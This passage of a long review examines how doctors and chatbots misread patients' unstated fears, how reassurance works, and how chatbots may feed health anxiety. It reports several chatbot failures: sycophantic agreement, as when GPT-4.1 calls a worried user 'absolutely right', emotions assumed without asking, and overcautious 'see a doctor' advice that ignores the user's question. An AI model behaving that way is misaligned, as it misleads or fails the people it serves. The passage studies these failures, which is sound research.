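The doctors also failed to notice when parents expected antibiotics. The researchers excluded visits in which the doctor recommended antibiotics immediately and the parent raised no question. In the remaining 318, 203 parents had said beforehand that antibiotics were probably or definitely necessary, but the doctors noticed such an expectation in only 70 visits. The exclusion makes the doctors look less perceptive than they were, because a doctor who sensed the expectation early may well have prescribed at once. Thinking a drug is necessary also isn't quite the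 same as wanting it.

The doctors seem to have relied on the wrong signs. Parents who questioned the treatment plan were no more likely than others to expect antibiotics, but doctors were 20 percentage points more likely to think they did. Parents who were very anxious about the illness were 29 points more likely to expect antibiotics, and the doctors didn't notice the difference.

Acting on a guess about what a parent wants can also provoke a reaction that seems to confirm the guess. When doctors ruled out antibiotics, with a remark such as "I don't think he needs antibiotics", parents were 24 percentage points more likely to question the plan. A doctor could then take the question as proof that the parent had wanted antibiotics all along. Mangione-Smith and colleagues suggest talking instead about what will make the child feel better. Similarly, if a chatbot tells a woman she doesn't need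 a brain scan when she hasn't mentioned one, she could question the advice, and the chatbot could then treat her question as proof that she had wanted a scan.

A weakness of this research is that the doctors reported their impressions after the visit, when they knew what they had prescribed. A doctor who has just given a child antibiotics for a cold has a motive to remember the parent as demanding, so part of the association may come from the prescription shaping the impression, rather than the reverse.

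Parents' actual wishes mattered more in Italy. *Why do paediatricians prescribe antibiotics?* reports interviews with 359 parents, of whom 62 expected an antibiotic. Parents who thought their child needed one had nearly ten times the odds of getting it. But the doctors wrongly thought parents wanted antibiotics in 24% of cases, and missed a real wish for them in 10.5%. If both figures are shares of all consultations, the doctors were right only about one in five times when they thought a parent wanted antibiotics.

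### Patients who wanted something other than treatment

Doctors misread adults as well. Little, Dorward and colleagues (2004), in *Importance of patient pressure and perceived pressure and perceived medical need*, studied 847 patients at five practices around Southampton. Before the consultation, patients wrote down whether they hoped for an examination, a prescription, a test or a referral. Afterwards the doctors recorded what they had done, how medically necessary it had been, and how much pressure they had felt.

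Medical need influenced the doctors' decisions most. But even after Little and colleagues adjusted for need and patients' preferences, doctors who felt under pressure had about three times the odds of prescribing or ordering a test. Their odds of making a referral were about eleven times as high, though the confidence interval ran from 2 to 55. The doctors themselves judged that patients had little or no need for 99 of the 216 investigations. The pressure doctors perceived was a better predictor of their actions than what patients had written down. When a test or treatment seems unnecessary, Little and colleagues advise doctors to ask patients directly what they expect.

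In *Do patients with unexplained physical symptoms pressurise general practitioners for somatic treatment?* (2004), Adele Ring, Christopher Dowrick, Peter Salmon and their colleagues analysed recordings of 36 patients in Merseyside whose symptoms no disease seemed to explain. Many doctors regard such patients as demanding. Thirty-four of the 36 got a physical intervention, such as a drug, a test or a referral, but only ten had asked for one, and none had asked for a test or a referral to a specialist.

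The patients did press their doctors in other ways. Twenty-two used words like "horrendous", 16 cited someone else, usually a relative, as evidence that the problem was real, and 17 indirectly undercut the doctor's explanations. One said they were scared because five relatives had died of lung cancer that "started with a lump". Ring and colleagues suggest that patients were struggling to get the doctor to take their suffering seriously, and that doctors may have mistaken this for a desire for treatment. They acknowledge that they can't tell from recordings what the patients wanted.

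Questionnaires help fill that gap. Humphris, Ring and Dowrick (2005), in *What do general practice patients want when they present medically unexplained symptoms*, compared 357 patients who had unexplained symptoms with 357 others who had seen the same doctors at about the same time. Those with unexplained symptoms wanted more emotional support than the other patients, but did not want treatment, explanation or reassurance any more than they did. A later paper, *Primary care consultations about medically unexplained symptoms* (2009), found that patients express a desire for explanation or physical treatment in a more indirect or guarded way, so Ring and colleagues' count of ten requests may miss some wishes.

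In 420 recordings of consultations about medically unexplained symptoms, patients who talked more about their symptoms were more likely to get a physical intervention, and those who talked more about their feelings and circumstances were less likely to get one (*Primary care consultations about medically unexplained symptoms*, 2007). This suggests that when a doctor misses the worry, a patient who doesn't feel heard may describe the pain again, more vividly, and get a prescription for it. A doctor who notices only the vivid language could ask what is behind it in a few seconds instead of guessing.

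### When a guess is worth making

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about headaches, and 20 of them fear a brain tumour. A detector reads their messages and flags those who seem afraid. It correctly flags 80% of the fearful, which is 16 people, and wrongly flags 20% of the other 80, which is also 16. The detector classifies 80 of the 100 people correctly, but only half of those it flags are afraid.

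Most of these people aren't afraid of a tumour, so even a modest error rate among the unafraid produces as many wrong flags as right ones. If only five of the 100 were afraid, the same detector would flag four people correctly and 19 wrongly.

Whether being right half the time is good enough depends on the benefit of a right guess, B, and the harm of a wrong one, H, both compared with saying nothing. If the guess has a probability p of being right, naming the worry gains pB − (1 − p)H on average, so it is better than saying nothing when p is greater than H/(B + H).

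If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot needs to be more than 50% sure before naming the fear, and naming it to the 32 flagged people gains nothing overall. If a wrong guess does a quarter as much harm, the chatbot needs to be more than 20% sure, and naming the fear to them is clearly worthwhile. If a wrong guess does three times as much harm, the chatbot needs to be more than 75% sure.

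A third option is to ask an open question, such as "When the headache comes on, what goes through your mind?" Suppose this brings out the fear in 60% of the people who have one, with the same benefit as a right guess, and wastes a little time for everyone else, counted as a loss of 0.05. The table uses B = 1 and adds up the gains and losses for the 32 flagged people.

| Cost of a wrong guess (C) | How sure the chatbot must be | Naming the tumour | Asking an open question |
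|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | +12 | +8.8 |
| 0.45 | 31% | +8.8 | +8.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | +8.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −32 | +8.8 |

Naming the worry does better than asking an open question only when wrong guesses do fairly little harm. Once C exceeds 0.45, the open question does better, mainly because people who aren't afraid never see the word "tumour". But if the question brought out only 30% of fears, its total would drop to 4, and naming would do better until C reached 0.75.

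The hospice doctors asked first and guessed only if the question failed. But a guess is less likely to be right after a failed question. Of the flagged people, 16 were afraid and 16 were not. When asked, about six of the 16 who were afraid would still not have said so, and the 16 others would have had no such fear to mention. The chance that a guess is right would therefore fall from 50% to about 29%, giving the chatbot less reason to name a tumour than it had before it asked.

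The hospice doctors' patients were very different. If 90 of 100 patients are thinking about death, and 60% of those say so when asked, then 36 of the 46 who don't say so are still thinking about it, and a doctor who guessed that they were would be right 78% of the time. A tactic that suits a hospice doctor could therefore work poorly for a chatbot answering questions about headaches.

The formula gives every right guess the same value, although a right guess may be unwelcome to someone who didn't want to discuss the fear. It also treats all 32 flagged people alike, even though someone who has just written "My aunt was only 46" is more likely to be afraid than someone who only typed in capitals. Failing to ask about suicidal thoughts can do so much harm that asking directly makes sense even when they are unlikely.

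### Language models that fill in a feeling

Chatbots can misread what a user wants, much as the paediatricians did. One patient in Cao and colleagues' diary study wanted advice on looking after themselves at home, and complained that the chatbot "kept telling me to see a doctor right away". That may have been the right advice, but it didn't answer the patient's question.

In one study, several mental health clinicians and trainees objected that chatbots assumed a user's emotional state instead of asking about it. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations in which a user was losing trust in a chatbot or withdrawing from it. ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 each wrote the next reply, and the 22 raters gave the replies an average of 2.99 out of 5. One rater said a reply "just kind of assumes that this person's in a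 lot of pain", and another said the models were validating feelings in a way that "might be really off".

When Lee and colleagues asked the models and the human experts to say what had gone wrong in each conversation, the models matched the researchers' detailed labels 90% to 100% of the time, and the experts only 56%. The experts often thought the text allowed more than one answer. One pointed out that a user's short replies could mean disengagement, or could just be how that person writes. The test favored confident choices because its conversations were adapted from a coding manual and had official answers, but with a real user the experts' hesitation would often be more useful.

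In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess what users wanted. (They use "assumption" as shorthand and don't claim that models hold beliefs.) When users asked for personal advice or described a conflict, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers. For questions about cancer, "emotional support" and "seeking reassurance" were among the most common. Human judges gave GPT-4o's guesses an average accuracy rating of 4.3 out of 5.

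The models may misread a message to a machine as if it were a message to a friend. Cheng and colleagues wrote 48 messages that seek validation without asking for it, some of them about health. People chose comfort or reassurance over information 94% of the time when they imagined a message going to another human, and 58% of the time when they imagined sending it to an AI. But the first question asked what the writer was seeking, while the second asked what support people would expect from an AI, and someone may want comfort from a chatbot without expecting much.

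Models' guesses can also become more certain without any new information. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 604 invented accounts of ambiguous social situations and asked for explanations four times in a row, without adding any facts. The answers became more certain, and were also more certain than when the researchers made the last request on its own, so the earlier conversation contributed to the certainty. Fong and colleagues suspect that the models treat a repeated question as a sign that the user is dissatisfied with uncertainty. The accounts weren't about health, and another language model scored the answers, but someone who asks a chatbot about the same headache every night could plausibly get increasingly certain answers too.

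Giving a chatbot more medical information doesn't necessarily help. For *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), Bali, Arakawa and colleagues collected questions that skin cancer patients asked a voice assistant, secretly operated by a researcher, while practising dressing a wound. One patient asked "Is this the tape?", which an assistant without a camera can't answer. The researchers then put the questions to seven language models. Giving the models the full procedure and a clinic handout reduced the average error rate from 68% to 55%, but six of the seven became more likely to move on to a later step before the patient had finished the current one. Explicitly instructing the models to avoid these mistakes reduced them but didn't eliminate them. By analogy, telling a chatbot not to assume feelings would probably help, but relying on that alone would be unwise.

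A chatbot that guesses at an unstated worry can mistake an ordinary feeling for an illness. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) found that models tended to interpret ordinary difficulties as symptoms of mental illness, particularly when playing a therapist. *MHSafeEval* (2026) grades this kind of mistake by severity. Speculating about a personality disorder is a milder case, while recommending a full psychiatric evaluation on thin evidence is among the worst. The harm from a wrong guess therefore depends on what the chatbot does about it. *MedConceal* (2026), a test of hidden concerns, found that GPT-5.2 often inferred concerns that patients had not disclosed.

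If a chatbot guesses at a worry, careful wording can limit the harm. *Move by Move* (2026), which is about how models conduct psychotherapy, includes guidance to offer an interpretation tentatively, tie it to something the person has said, and invite correction. A chatbot could write: "You mentioned that your aunt was only 46. I wondered if she's been on your mind with this headache, but I may have that wrong." This gives the woman an easy way to say no and doesn't mention a tumour. "I may be wrong, but are you afraid of a brain tumour?" is just as tentative, but it would introduce the idea of a tumour to someone who hadn't thought of one.

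### Differences of culture and language

Doctors in Los Angeles judged the expectations of some groups of parents less accurately than those of others. Mangione-Smith and colleagues compared Hispanic and non-Hispanic white parents with similar middling incomes and education. Doctors were 14 percentage points less likely to think the Hispanic parents expected antibiotics, although these parents were, if anything, more likely to expect them. All the visits were in English, so a language barrier can't explain the gap. But the researchers compared several groups, and a single difference of this size could be due to chance.

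Doctors can also guess wrongly about patients from their own country. *Parents’ expectations for the management of pediatric diarrhea in the clinical setting* draws on interviews with 36 parents and 18 hospital doctors in Bangladesh. Most parents thought antibiotics were better than other medicines, but most didn't expect them for their child's diarrhoea. Some doctors knew that parents thought antibiotics were better and wrongly assumed that every parent expected a prescription for them.

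For language models, the risk may lie in what they treat as a normal amount of emotion. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) warns that models may mistake culturally normal restraint for disengagement, or a culture's usual way of talking for avoidance. This warning is not a measured result, but it fits with Randhawa and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o identified more emotion in patients' questions than the study's two Pakistani annotators did.

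Telling a chatbot to adjust for culture could easily make it worse at judging what patients fear. If it learns that people from a certain country understate their fears, it may infer fear from every calm message sent by someone from that country. A user's country or first language is weak evidence about what she is afraid of. It is a better reason for the chatbot to avoid idioms when it asks about her worries, and to accept a brief answer without reading anything into it.

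### When a guess goes into a record

A user can easily correct a wrong guess that the chatbot makes in conversation, but she may never see one that it saves to its memory. Fong and colleagues found that when the user in their accounts mentioned symptoms of depression, 38.9% of the models' first explanations of an unrelated social event were negative, compared with 30.5% when the user mentioned no such symptoms. A saved note that a user is anxious could affect later answers in a similar way, even if she never said so.

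Saving a guess therefore makes a mistake more harmful. In the invented example, if a wrong guess does 0.25 units of harm in conversation but 3 in a permanent record, the chatbot should be more than 20% sure before voicing the guess and more than 75% sure before saving it. Even then, it would do better to save what she said and the date, without its interpretation.

Naming an unstated worry is riskier still if the chatbot sends a summary to a doctor. Suppose the woman writes that she has had a headache for three weeks and that her aunt was only 46, and the summary reads "Anxious about brain tumour, would like a scan." She has said neither of these things, but the doctor has no reason to doubt the summary because it reads like something she said. He may feel under pressure to order a scan, and Little and colleagues found that such pressure is associated with more tests, whatever the patient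 wants. Or he may put the headache down to anxiety and examine her less carefully.

Doubt can also disappear as text passes from one document to another. Fong and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Du, Lu and Qu that tests whether rewritten clinical text preserves uncertainty about a diagnosis. A guess about a patient's worry could lose its uncertainty in the same way. "Might be thinking about her aunt" could become "concerned about family history" in a summary and then "health anxiety" in a problem list, and each change would look like routine editing.

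But the chatbot would waste an opportunity if it passed on nothing. Her doctor missed the fear because he had no reason to ask about it, and one line from the chatbot could give him a reason. A better summary would be: "Headache on and off for three weeks. Mentioned that her aunt 'was only 46' but did not say what happened to her. Has not been asked about worries." The doctor could then ask about the aunt, and would know that nobody had confirmed that the patient was afraid.

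The chatbot should also let her review and edit the summary before sending it. She may have told the chatbot about her aunt because it wasn't her doctor. If she deletes the line about her aunt, her doctor will learn only that she has a headache and how long she has had it, which is all she told him the first time.

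## Reassuring a worried person

Suppose she leaves in the line about her aunt. Her doctor reads it, sees her again, and tells her there is nothing to worry about. He is almost certainly right, but he hasn't said what she needn't worry about. He has answered her if she takes him to mean a tumour. But if she thinks he means her blood pressure, which never worried her, she may go home believing that he skipped the part about her aunt.

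False reassurance means telling someone there is no need to worry when the facts don't support that claim, or without addressing what they are actually afraid of. A doctor can therefore give false reassurance without saying anything untrue.

### Replaying the visit to the patient

Giroldi, Veldhuijzen and colleagues (2014) filmed visits to 12 Dutch GPs to find out which remarks reassure people (*Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious*). They picked 21 patients, mostly ones whose GP had rated reassurance as an important goal of the visit. The GPs didn't expect serious disease in any of them. An interviewer then visited each patient at home, nearly always the same day, and played the film. Patients stopped it whenever something had made them more or less worried, and explained what they had been thinking.

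Patients described four basic worries: that they had a serious disease, that the problem would damage their body further, that the treatment would harm them, and that the problem would spoil their life. What reassured them depended on the worry. Patients who feared heart disease wanted evidence that their heart was fine, and often a harmless explanation for the pain as well. Patients who feared getting worse wanted to know what they could do about it. For those struggling to live with their problems, a doctor who listened was reassuring in itself. One of them, aged 65, felt ready to be "put out with the garbage", a feeling that a normal blood test would not have eased much.

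The patients mentioned nothing that directly countered a fear of the treatment. Several were afraid of side effects, but none had said so during the visit, so their GPs had no chance to respond. Giroldi and colleagues suggest that patients may feel uncomfortable questioning the doctor's plan.

Another patient had come about reduced kidney function and rated their worry beforehand as 0 out of 10. At home, the patient said their mother had died of kidney disease and they had been worried it might be hereditary. A chatbot that asks users to rate their worry could also get a zero from someone who is worried.

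Some of the most effective reassurance came from ordinary medical work that the patient understood. A patient with chest pain was relieved to be able to answer "no" when the GP asked about sweating and nausea. Another liked hearing the findings during the examination. When the doctor looked into the eyes of the woman with the headache, he could have taken five seconds to say, "I'm looking for signs of pressure inside the skull, and I can't see any."

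The study relies on what patients remembered and were willing to say. No patient criticised their own GP, even when asked what else would have helped, and the GPs knew the research was about reassurance. Nobody has shown by experiment that matching reassurance to the patient's worry works better, though it would be surprising if it didn't.

### Sympathy and explanation

Researchers distinguish two ways of reassuring a patient. Affective reassurance makes the patient feel cared for, through warmth, sympathy and general remarks such as "I don't think you should worry". Cognitive reassurance changes what the patient believes, for example by explaining the symptoms, ruling out a particular disease or describing what is likely to happen next.

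In *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (2013), Pincus, Holt and colleagues examined whether sympathy or explanation does more good. They were testing Coia and Morley's theory that sympathy relieves worry quickly, but the relief wears off because the patient has learned nothing to fall back on when the pain returns. According to the theory, sympathy also leaves patients less motivated to take in an explanation. If so, a doctor who comforts first and explains later would be undermining the explanation.

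From more than 16,000 abstracts, the team found only 16 studies that measured both kinds of reassurance and then followed patients up. Eight linked explanation to better results straight after the visit, such as fewer concerns or feeling more able to cope. Seven linked it to improved symptoms later on, and three to less use of health care. The results for sympathy were mixed immediately after the visit. In three of the better studies, patients who received more sympathy had worse symptoms or less improvement later.

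Doctors may be kinder to patients who are doing badly, which would produce the same pattern. Two of those three studies adjusted for patients' initial condition, and the third found no link between patients' initial pain and how the doctor talked to them. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a doctor can notice despair that no questionnaire has recorded. Most of the studies also followed patients for no more than four months, so it isn't clear how long the benefit of an explanation lasts.

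Some of the same researchers later surveyed 318 British patients who had recently seen a GP about low back pain (Holt, Mansell and colleagues, 2017, *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*). Those who said the doctor had told them everything would be fine had slightly less pain three months later, although the theory had predicted that general optimism would do no lasting good. Patients who had received more explanation also had slightly less pain at that point.

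But among patients who were already anxious, low or inclined to expect the worst, more general optimism was associated with more depression three months later, while among the others it was associated with less. The difference is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It was the only significant result among 16 combinations of reassurance and outcome, more than half of the patients had dropped out, and the result disappeared when the researchers estimated the missing answers. Together, all the kinds of reassurance explained between 1% and 8% of the variation in how patients were doing at three months.

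Part of the confusion may come from treating kindness and "don't worry" as the same thing, as the 2013 review did. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* (Belton, Birkinshaw and Pincus, 2022) separates them. Joletta Belton was a firefighter until persistent hip pain ended her career. Clinicians assured her that her surgery had succeeded and that they had done everything possible. She writes that "'There's nothing wrong' was not reassuring when things definitely do not feel right". After seven years, a practitioner asked for her whole story and told her that her fears were reasonable. She says she could take in new information only after that.

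By her account, sympathy made the explanation easier to absorb, which is the opposite of what Coia and Morley's theory predicts. This is one person's experience, but it fits interviews in which patients with back problems valued a caring tone and found remarks like "trust me, you will be fine" patronising. There seems to be no good reason for a doctor or chatbot to be cold, but the evidence is against relying on general optimism, especially with someone who is already distressed.

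### What a normal test result settles

The woman with the headache might think that only a brain scan could reassure her. Rolfe and Burton (2013) pooled 14 randomised trials in which 3,828 patients who were unlikely to be seriously ill were either sent for a test or not tested. Petrie and Sherriff (2013) summarise the results in the title of their commentary, *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*. Testing had no clear effect on worry about illness (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.39) or on whether symptoms persisted (0.99, 0.85 to 1.15). Tested patients did go back to the doctor slightly less often.

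The title overstates the evidence. Only three of the trials measured worry about illness, and their result is compatible with tests cutting the odds of worry by almost half or raising them by more than a third. The trials also compared tested patients with untested ones, whose worry may have faded by itself. A scan can greatly relieve a patient even if she is no calmer six months later than she would have been without it.

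Something like this happened in a trial at a headache clinic in south London, where researchers offered brain scans to about half of 150 patients with chronic daily headache. After three months, the patients offered a scan were less worried about a serious cause than the others. After a year, there was no difference. (Among patients who were anxious or depressed, the offer did save money, because they used less health care afterwards.)

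How long the relief lasts depends a lot on the person's health anxiety, a lasting tendency to fear serious illness. *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy* (Lucock, Morley and colleagues, 1997) followed 60 patients after a doctor had examined their stomachs with a camera and told them there was "nothing seriously wrong". Their worry fell sharply at once. In patients with high health anxiety, it rose again significantly within 24 hours and was still raised a year later. In those with medium health anxiety, the relief generally lasted.

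Symptoms that continue after a normal result can also keep a patient worried. In *Opening Pandora's box*, a study of 40 patients referred for an ultrasound scan of the heart, all ten who had gone because of symptoms were still anxious about their heart afterwards. Petrie and Sherriff suggest that patients may take a normal result to mean "the doctor hasn't found what is wrong yet". They recommend giving patients a less serious explanation for their symptoms, because someone with chest pain still has to attribute it to something.

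Timing may matter too. In *Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients' reassurance*, Petrie, Müller and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 92 people with chest pain to three groups before an exercise test of the heart. One group got the usual practical instructions. Another also got a pamphlet explaining what a normal result would mean and what else could cause chest pain. The third got the pamphlet and a short talk with a psychologist, who told them that many people with chest pain worry about their heart, that after a normal result their risk of heart disease would be no higher than anyone else's, and that their pain was real even if the heart wasn't causing it.

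A month after a normal result, 69% of the patients who had talked with the psychologist counted as reassured, compared with 40% of those who had only the pamphlet and 35% of those with the usual instructions. Chest pain persisted in 17%, 28% and 36% of these groups, respectively. Each group had only about 25 patients after the researchers excluded those with abnormal results. Patients counted as reassured if they scored above the middle of the whole sample, so the 69% doesn't mean that about two thirds of patients stopped worrying.

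The pamphlet contained the same main points as the talk but did little on its own to reassure patients, so chatbot designers should be cautious about assuming that a good written explanation is enough. A chatbot could also hold the conversation, and the days before a scan would be a sensible time, but nobody seems to have tested whether this works as well as talking to a psychologist.

### Three typed messages

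A conversation probably reassures a patient better than a pamphlet only if the patient can say what the explanation left out. On DX Doctor, a Chinese medical consultation website, patients can send only three messages, all typed, while doctors can type or record their replies. Jin and Tay (2025), in *Delivering reassurance in online medical consultations*, used conversation analysis to study how doctors there reassure people.

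The doctors often added *hao-bu-hao*, roughly "alright?", to remarks like "no need to worry". In person, the patient could reply at that point, but online she gets the whole message at once, and by the time she can type, the doctor has already moved on to treatment or started to end the consultation. Jin and Tay argue that by using the phrase, the doctor softens the instruction to stop worrying without really asking for the patient's view, and treats her as if she had already agreed.

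One patient returned to the site because she was still anxious about her blood pressure. She felt an urge to measure it whenever she noticed a physical sensation. The doctor told her that her results were normal, said her blood pressure was unrelated to her symptoms, offered another explanation and told her not to worry, adding "alright?" He then invited her to raise any "other" problems, which treated this one as finished. She answered "alright", but then indicated that she wasn't fully reassured and blamed this on her overthinking.

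The patient had only three messages, so it was reasonable for her to call her worry overthinking, which let her mention it without asking the doctor to do anything about it. She had used her first message to describe the problem. Pressing the point would have taken another, which she might have needed for a question about her tablets, and would have meant disagreeing with a doctor who had just been patient with her.

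Another patient had noticed that their stools had changed colour, and wrote in the first message that they were afraid of having cancer and dying. The doctor began and ended his reply with "don't worry". In between, he listed other causes, explained why cancer was unlikely in a young person and described what to watch for. The patient thanked him and moved on to other medical concerns. Because the patient had named the fear at the start, the doctor could devote his reply to it.

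Jin and Tay chose a handful of exchanges from a collection of more than 156,000 to illustrate how the phrase works, and didn't count how many patients stayed worried. The second patient's thank-you doesn't prove that they felt better. Chatbots usually let people write as often as they like, but more than half of the users in Paruchuri and colleagues' collection sent only one message. If someone does reply "ok thanks" to a chatbot, that is no better evidence that they are reassured than the "alright" the doctor got.

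### Warm replies and easy agreement

A chatbot can express a lot of sympathy without addressing what the person is worried about. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a test case about a teacher who found a lump near her collarbone three weeks ago and has an appointment to get it checked. She asks for reassurance instead of solutions, but says it helps for "maybe twelve minutes". GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, replied that it was "honestly honored to be the borrowed voice for now". It told her she was absolutely right that sometimes the best anyone can do is keep repeating kind, true things.

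Language models acting as judges gave this model 9.0 for holding back advice, compared with 4.5 for the newer GPT-5. The reply respected her request, and a real user might have been grateful for the company. But a good score for restraint doesn't show that the reply addressed her fear. The passage the paper quotes doesn't mention the lump or what she thinks it is, and it recommends repetition to someone who has just explained that reassurance wears off in twelve minutes.

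The model's "absolutely right" is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, are concerned about models that agree with a user's fears. If someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, a model may list remote possibilities in an even-handed tone and so make the fear seem reasonable.

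Models can also agree when users play down their fears. Suppose someone types, "It's probably nothing, I'm just being silly." A chatbot could reply, "You're probably right, and it's great that you're keeping it in perspective." The reply might be accurate, but people who are sure a symptom is nothing don't usually ask about it. The patient who blamed her overthinking was still worried, and a doctor who agreed with her would have given her one more reason to keep quiet. If the symptom is serious, agreeing could also delay treatment.

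It is unclear how often chatbots do this, since researchers have focused more on chatbots agreeing with users' fears and opinions. Contradicting the user would be no better, because "No, you're right to be worried" could frighten somebody who really was just checking. The chatbot could instead ask about the doubt in "probably" by saying, "What made you wonder about it?" A person who isn't worried can answer that in a few words.

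Doctors sometimes tell patients less than the full truth to comfort them. One GP interviewed for *Balancing efficiency and misinterpretation* preferred not to tell patients that they could still have cancer despite normal blood tests, and would rather talk about being "thrilled" to get such results at the age of 80. GPs in the study found it easier to reassure patients who already knew them. A family doctor can notice at the next visit that the patient has lost weight and revise the earlier assessment. A chatbot that has never examined anyone has much less justification for making the news sound better than it is.

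### Asking for reassurance again and again

For some people, even an accurate and specific answer doesn't help for long. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to do things that relieve the distress (compulsions). Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. The answer brings relief, but the doubt returns and the person asks again. People with severe health anxiety can fall into a similar cycle.

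Relatives eventually get tired of answering or refuse, whereas a chatbot is available all night and can rephrase its answer as often as the user likes. Zaboski and colleagues argue that such easy reassurance could interfere with exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD. In this treatment, patients face what they fear without checking or asking for reassurance, and so learn that the disaster doesn't happen and that they can bear not knowing. Getting an answer within seconds may prevent them from learning this. The argument is plausible, but Zaboski and colleagues present it as a set of hypotheses and note that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning.

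The most direct evidence comes from what people with OCD write about their own use. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, 31 of which described compulsions involving AI. People wrote that they used chatbots to get reassurance, confess or make decisions, and many asked how to stop. One person suspected that their friends thought they were better, when they had only started sending their obsessive thoughts to ChatGPT. But another said that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. One person reported that ChatGPT had refused to keep reassuring them, and another that a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions.

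Barkhuff concludes that current chatbots harm people with OCD. The posts make that a serious possibility but don't prove it. They came from a keyword search of a forum where people go for help, so users who were coping well had less reason to post, and nobody measured symptoms. Several people also said they would otherwise have asked their parents or friends. Although a mother can learn to stop answering the same questions, someone who asks a chatbot instead of her may be getting no more reassurance than before.

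Other recent work is also suggestive at best. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* found that dependence on chatbots was associated with anxiety, but measured both at the same time, so anxious students may simply use chatbots more. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes a single patient. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* says that direct evidence of AI causing cyberchondria, in which searching for health information online feeds a person's anxiety, is "not yet established".

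Older research suggests that the effect of looking up symptoms online depends on the user. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing against overcautious medical answers from AI, cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking their symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved. Lucock and colleagues saw a similar split in how patients responded to a doctor. If chatbots have the same effect, the average change in anxiety across all users could be near zero while some people got steadily worse.

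The evidence of benefit is about as limited. In *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026), the first author examines three years of his own conversations with ChatGPT about panic attacks, which can feel like a heart attack. He used ChatGPT in 31 of 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms. Explanations made familiar sensations less frightening, and over the three years he became less afraid of his prescribed medication and less likely to phone friends or family during an attack. But advice was hard to follow during an attack, new symptoms brought the fear back, and some replies led him to do more checking.

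He was also taking medication and seeing professionals, so the improvement can't all be attributed to ChatGPT. He coded all the conversations himself. He may have called friends less often because he was coping better, or because he was asking ChatGPT for reassurance instead. Pan and colleagues also cite a four-week trial, with 41 patients, of a scripted chatbot that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for panic disorder. Panic became significantly less severe in the chatbot group but not in a group given a book. That is encouraging, but comparing each group with its own starting point doesn't show that the chatbot did better than the book. And a scripted treatment programme is very different from a general chatbot that answers whatever a frightened person types.

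Researchers have found that some people are unhappy with their own use of chatbots, while others find them helpful. They have also described how reassurance could worsen health anxiety, but haven't shown that it does. A trial could randomly assign people with health anxiety to a chatbot that answers freely or to one that limits repeated reassurance, and measure their symptoms over several months.

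Barkhuff suggests chatbots could decline to answer questions a user keeps asking, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. Pan and colleagues also want a stopping point for repeated checking. A flat refusal would be risky, though, because the tenth message about chest pain may describe a new kind of pain. The chatbot would have to ask whether anything had changed before deciding that it had already answered the question.

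### One message, two answers

Suppose the woman with the headache writes: "GP looked in my eyes, said all fine, just tension. No other symptoms. But my aunt died of a brain tumour at 46 and hers started with headaches. I'm being silly, aren't I?"

One chatbot replies: "You're not being silly at all, and I'm so sorry about your aunt. Of course this is on your mind. But your doctor has checked you over and says it's just tension, so try not to worry. You're in good hands."

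Another replies: "I'm sorry about your aunt. It makes sense that you'd think of her. For someone with a headache and no other symptoms, the chance of a brain tumour is about 1 in 1,000. Your GP looked in your eyes partly to check for pressure inside the skull, which a tumour can cause. That can't rule one out by itself, but it's a good sign. Most brain tumours don't run in families, though it's worth telling your GP about your aunt if he doesn't know. You'd need to see someone promptly if the headaches keep getting worse, or if you notice weakness, vomiting or a change in your sight. What seems the same as when your aunt's illness began?"

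Both replies are kind, and neither contains anything false. The first reply's reason for her to stop worrying is what the doctor said, which she already knew when she wrote the message. It gives her nothing new to think about if she wakes at night with another headache. The second can use the word "tumour" because she used it first. It explains what the eye examination was for, talks about her aunt directly, and tells her what would change that assessment. Its closing question lets her mention a detail that the explanation missed, perhaps that her aunt's doctor had also called it tension.

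The second reply may also fail if she has severe health anxiety. She may remember only "can't rule one out" and return the next night with the same question. A longer answer with more statistics would probably stop reassuring her just as quickly. If she comes back, the chatbot should first ask whether anything has changed. If nothing has, it could tell her that last night's answer still stands, that going over it again may not help for long, and that the fear itself would be worth mentioning to her GP.

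## Judging urgency when symptoms or distress are played down

Suppose she comes back a week later and types, "Still got that headache. Was sick twice this morning but it's probably something I ate. My husband says I'm fussing." The vomiting is new, and it is one of the signs that mean she should see a doctor promptly. She has reported it, but along with a harmless explanation and her husband's opinion.

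Until now, the chatbot's worst likely mistake was to leave her frightened, but this time it could leave her ill. If it goes by her tone and tells her to rest, it may under-triage her, meaning it advises less urgent care than she needs. If it sends everybody with a headache to hospital, it over-triages most of them, so they spend a night in a waiting room and sicker patients wait longer.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

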